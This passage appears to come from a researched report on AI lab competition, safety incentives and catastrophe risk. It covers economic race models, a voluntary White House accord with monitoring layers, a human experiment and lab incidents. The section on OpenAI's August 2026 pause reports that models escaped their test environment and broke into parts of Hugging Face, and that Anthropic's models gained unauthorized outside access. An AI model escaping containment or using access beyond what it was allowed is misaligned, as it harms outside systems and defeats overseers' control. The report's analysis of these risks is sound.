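Gan adds up monthly rates of danger, so these figures are not quite percentage points of the probability of catastrophe. If a common rule binds all three labs, their chances of winning stay the same and the calculation includes all of the danger. The labs would then accept any delay that reduces the danger by at least 0.25 percent.

| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
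|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs in a race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If every lab also had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the probability would fall to 4.1 percent.

The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that comes from the prize for speed depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all of the danger that its own research adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The prize and the uncounted danger reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores most of the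 danger is freer to chase the prize.

The 18 months and 75 percent for the race are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect that group's judgment. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The results for the common rule follow from the model, but they change with the inputs. If the race carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the contest's share of the gap is 69 percent when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when Gan removes it second, or 44 percent on average. If the probability is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest fits the assumed behavior, because the other motives already lead labs to put more than half their compute into research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates of that probability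 are only 5 to 10 percent.

Two further assumptions matter more for the data center argument. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and it leaves income from customers out of their payoff. Over a 69-month takeoff, compute would grow almost 3,000-fold while the labs used less than a thousandth of it for capability research. Someone would have to pay for those chips, and customers would have to find uses for most of them. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), acknowledges that predicting how regulation changes the demand for compute would require accounting for investment, construction times and customer revenue, and that compute freed for customers has value only to the extent that they can use it. If investors responded to a slower race by building less, the common rule would lengthen takeoff even more,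 but some labs might not survive until the end.

The model also holds constant the share of compute that goes to safety. It can therefore show how moving faster leaves less time for safety research, but not whether a hurried lab would skip its tests.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding." Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start."

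Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord includes no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. It leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

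Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race because each lab would still gain as much from arriving early. The audits could reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, but the labs would offset part of that benefit by doing more capability research. When every lab's safety share in the model rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

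A voluntary promise to slow down would also achieve little in the model unless everyone kept it. If one lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such promises. In their model, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

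Gan's prediction follows almost directly from how the model represents the accord. In the model, audits can change only safety effort, so the only effect they can have on speed is to make labs go faster. A real board committee could postpone a release after a bad audit, but the model leaves out that decision. It also doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

### When rivals might slow down by themselves

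Companies can have a selfish reason to slow down if a disaster would end their own profits. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, only restraint can last. The leader may still get somewhat ahead of safety, but then it pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If racing together raises both firms' profits by 4 percent a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, keeping pace with safety raises profits by only 2 percent a year. Restraint is then the better joint choice once racing carries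 more than about a 2 percent annual risk of disaster, though each firm may still be tempted to cheat. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make restraint easier, while hidden progress makes it harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The model assumes that development costs nothing, so it leaves out the financial pressure a firm might face during a long pause.

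Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about the United States and China. Tan assumes that the winner takes everything and that a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, whoever caused it. In a simplified version, suppose that deploying AGI first costs 20 and has a 90 percent chance of bringing in 100, but a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. A country that deploys first loses 30 on average (90 − 20 − 100), while one that waits as its rival deploys loses 100. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. The loss from a catastrophe is the same in either case, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Smaller disasters along the way do not stop the race either. Making whoever deploys bear more of the damage, or leaving the loser something of value, could give countries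 a reason to wait. But the result depends on the rival deploying anyway. If one country's restraint can persuade the other to hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting also lowers the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the loss affects the decision again.

### Where debt would enter

The main limit of this evidence is that none of these models combines debt or committed costs with a choice about safety. The BIS paper covers debt but not safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cover safety, but the firms in their model start with resources and owe nothing for them. Tan includes the cost of investing, but a country pays that cost when it deploys, so it faces no pressure from lenders beforehand.

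*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) comes closer. It models a lab's decision about when to release a model while defenders repair software vulnerabilities, and it includes a cost of delay. That cost could include interest and rent, but outsiders cannot observe it, so the paper tries a range of values instead of estimating it from a lab's finances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also discusses the cost of delay, but as market share lost to less cautious competitors. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a comparison with early airlines, which had thin margins because of the high fixed costs of aircraft, and some of which cut corners on safety. It noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

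Gan's formula makes it possible to estimate roughly how much debt might matter. If a month's delay also costs a lab a share *c* of its value, the reduction in danger that it demands in return becomes

3 × (0.25 + 2.5 + *c*) percent a month.

Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In section 2's example, leaving a fifth of an $80 billion site idle for three months costs $1.1 billion, or about 0.03 percent of OpenAI's value per month. This raises the 8.3 percent by less than 0.1 percentage points. Leaving the whole site idle raises it by about 0.4 points. But if the same delay made a funding round fail and cost the company a tenth of its value, *c* would be 3.3 percent a month and the total would more than double, to about 18 percent. On these numbers, idle chips matter very little compared with competition, but a threat to a lab's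 funding could matter more than competition does.

The same formula shows why Gan's results cannot rule out an effect of debt. Gan set the strength of the contest at a level that would explain why labs put half their compute into research. If lenders or investors already make labs hurry, part of the effect Gan attributes to the prize comes from that pressure.

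## How people and AI companies behave under competition

The economic models assume that labs follow their incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race by paying them to run imaginary technology companies. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each person got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

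The players competed in pairs. In every round, both chose at the same moment between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. They also earned points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, so the average was nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

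Suppose that player A opens with Unsafe and player B with Safe. A earns 2.4 points and moves 1.5 steps, while B earns 0.6 points and moves one. If both play Safe for the next eight rounds, A wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, A's chance of a setback is only 60 ÷ 9 ≈ 6.7 percent, so A can expect

(2.4 + 8 + 100) × 0.933 ≈ 103 points,

and B gets 8.6. If A had also opened with Safe, they would have tied at 59 points each. A single Unsafe choice can therefore capture nearly the whole prize, unless the rival responds in kind.

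If both players keep responding in kind, they can lose most of what they would have earned by playing Safe. The last two columns below assume a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | How often players chose Unsafe | Expected points each, both always Unsafe | Points each, both always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 59 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the players were not. Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. A player's general taste for gambling, which the researchers measured beforehand, made no clear difference.

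Players' choices depended most on the rival's last move. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This result is barely statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

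The players started the race with no prior investment, debts or costs to recover, so the experiment tests the effect of competition but not of spending. It also can't measure the full effect of competition, because every player had a rival. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt people who had no say in its release.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. The results are a poor guide to what executives would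 do. Some of the models probably could not follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, recalled the rules correctly in 97 percent of tests but worked out how a move changed the race in only 22 percent.

### What money already spent does to people

People often let sunk costs sway their decisions. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes an experiment in which people buying season tickets at a university theater randomly received either no discount or a discount of $2 or $7 on the $15 price. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those who got a discount used about 3.3. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

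In another experiment, students imagined running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, just as a competitor began selling a better one. When the project was already 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 students chose to pay for the rest. When the project had not yet begun, only 10 of 60 chose to spend the last $1 million of the research budget on it. Students with a partly built plane also thought it more likely to succeed. Having taken economics courses did not reduce the effect.

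Later evidence mostly supports them. Across about 100 samples collected up to 2013, the average effect is moderate, roughly half a standard deviation. In an experiment by Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), 23 percent of people kept a lottery they had worked to earn when they could have swapped it for a strictly better one. But *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found no standard sunk-cost bias when people decided whether to put more money into a project. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one mixed and one failed attempt to repeat a well-known 1976 study in which business students put more money into their own bad decisions.

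Company boards have advisers and more time to think than a student filling in a questionnaire. The closest evidence on them is *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025), a study of mergers in which the buyer had promised a fixed number of its own shares. If the whole stock market rose between the signing and the closing, the purchase cost more for reasons unrelated to the business being bought. Buyers that paid more for this reason were later less likely to sell the business. The rate of sales was 8 to 9 percent lower when this cost was fairly high than when it was fairly low, so for every 100 buyers that would otherwise have sold, about 91 or 92 did. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in charge.

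That suggests AI companies may not ignore what they have spent, since the executives who approved the big data centers mostly still run them. But these studies are about whether people continue with something, not whether they hurry. A lab that has spent a fortune on a model may find it hard to abandon the model when tests show that it is dangerous, but it may just as easily spend another three months trying to repair it.

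### Six cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

| Date | What happened | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly cut its safety testing time | Competition, according to press reports |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to loosen safeguards if a rival did | Competition, in the company's own policy |
| August 2026 | Anthropic declined to pause | Neither: it considered its safeguards sufficient |
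| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Neither: safety |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon left Anthropic | Competition |
| October 2026 | David Robinson left OpenAI | Neither: launch pace and company culture |

The reasons given don't include debt, a funding round or a revenue target. That is only weak evidence that money played no part, because a company that hopes to sell shares is unlikely to announce that it rushed a model to impress investors, and safety researchers may not know what the finance department wants.

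The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Testers had been able to spend six months on GPT-4, and one current tester called the new schedule "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was racing. The Financial Times report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance (TechBriefly, 2025, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*). When the publication Obsolete asked about the cut, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework,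 its policy on dangerous capabilities.

**Safety policy.** *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the framework's critical risks. The update also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision. These clauses are the most direct evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments, because the companies wrote them. However, a rival's conduct triggers them, not a company's financial obligations. They also permit companies to loosen safeguards but don't show that any company has done so.

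In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its model development even though it depended heavily on outside capital. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold. In July, OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company also couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays," and it estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. GPT-6 still came out in September.

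Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. If the need for money decided whether a company paused, the one that relied more on investors should have pressed on. But OpenAI had also had the worse accident. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems too, but only after its testers mistakenly gave them an internet connection.

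Competition can also reward caution. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the pause. Heidecke had already left by then, and so had several others in senior safety roles. Losing its best researchers to a rival sets a lab back, as a late launch does. Freedman also expected "market pressures" to influence how long the new efforts would last.

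Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, blamed the race directly. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026, *Scoop*). He gave up his shares in the company to leave, which suggests he is sincere but doesn't show which corners Anthropic cut. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other important staff endorsed Coxon's warning but stayed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their agreement matters because people who resign are usually less satisfied than those who stay.

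Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, argued in The Atlantic that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). OpenAI releases models and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. The rush could come from rivals, investors or ambition, and Robinson's criticism, as reported, is consistent with all three.

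### Google and OpenAI compared

If financial pressure makes labs hurry, OpenAI should release models more often than Google, which is much richer, and give outside testers less time.

OpenAI appears to have released models more often than Google in 2025, but most of the difference disappears if updated versions count. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, with gaps of 97 and 29 days. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 238 days apart. It also released updated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro on May 6 and June 5. If those count, its gaps that spring were 42 and 30 days.

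Labs publish their safety results in *system cards*, which Google calls model cards. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 22 days after it released the model to the public with the label "experimental." OpenAI had launched its research tool, deep research, on February 2 and published the card on February 25. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, but even a company with as much cash as Google can launch first and publish its safety results afterward. The most useful figure for this comparison would be the number of days that outside testers had, which the cards don't routinely give.

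### Why the cause stays hidden

There are only about five frontier labs, so comparing them gives weak evidence about whether relying on outside money makes a lab release models faster. Suppose two of the five depend heavily on outside money and those two release their models fastest. Five labs form ten possible pairs, so even this perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten. The two labs would also differ from the others in their leaders, products and number of customers, any of which could explain their speed.

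Testing methods have changed at the same time as financing, so the number of days spent testing a model before launch can't show on its own whether a company was careless. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and OpenAI now monitors its models throughout training instead of waiting until they are finished. A week of testing before launch may therefore follow months of other checks. A small update also needs less testing than a new generation, while a more capable model needs more.

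Outsiders rarely see the records that could show how AI companies behave under competition. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, safety procedures were so closed off that "I could never really tell what we had promised."

The merger study suggests a better method, which is to find a change in a lab's finances unrelated to its models, such as a fall in the whole stock market shortly before the lab planned to sell shares. Researchers would then check the lab's internal schedule to see whether managers moved a launch forward or cut testing time after the fall.
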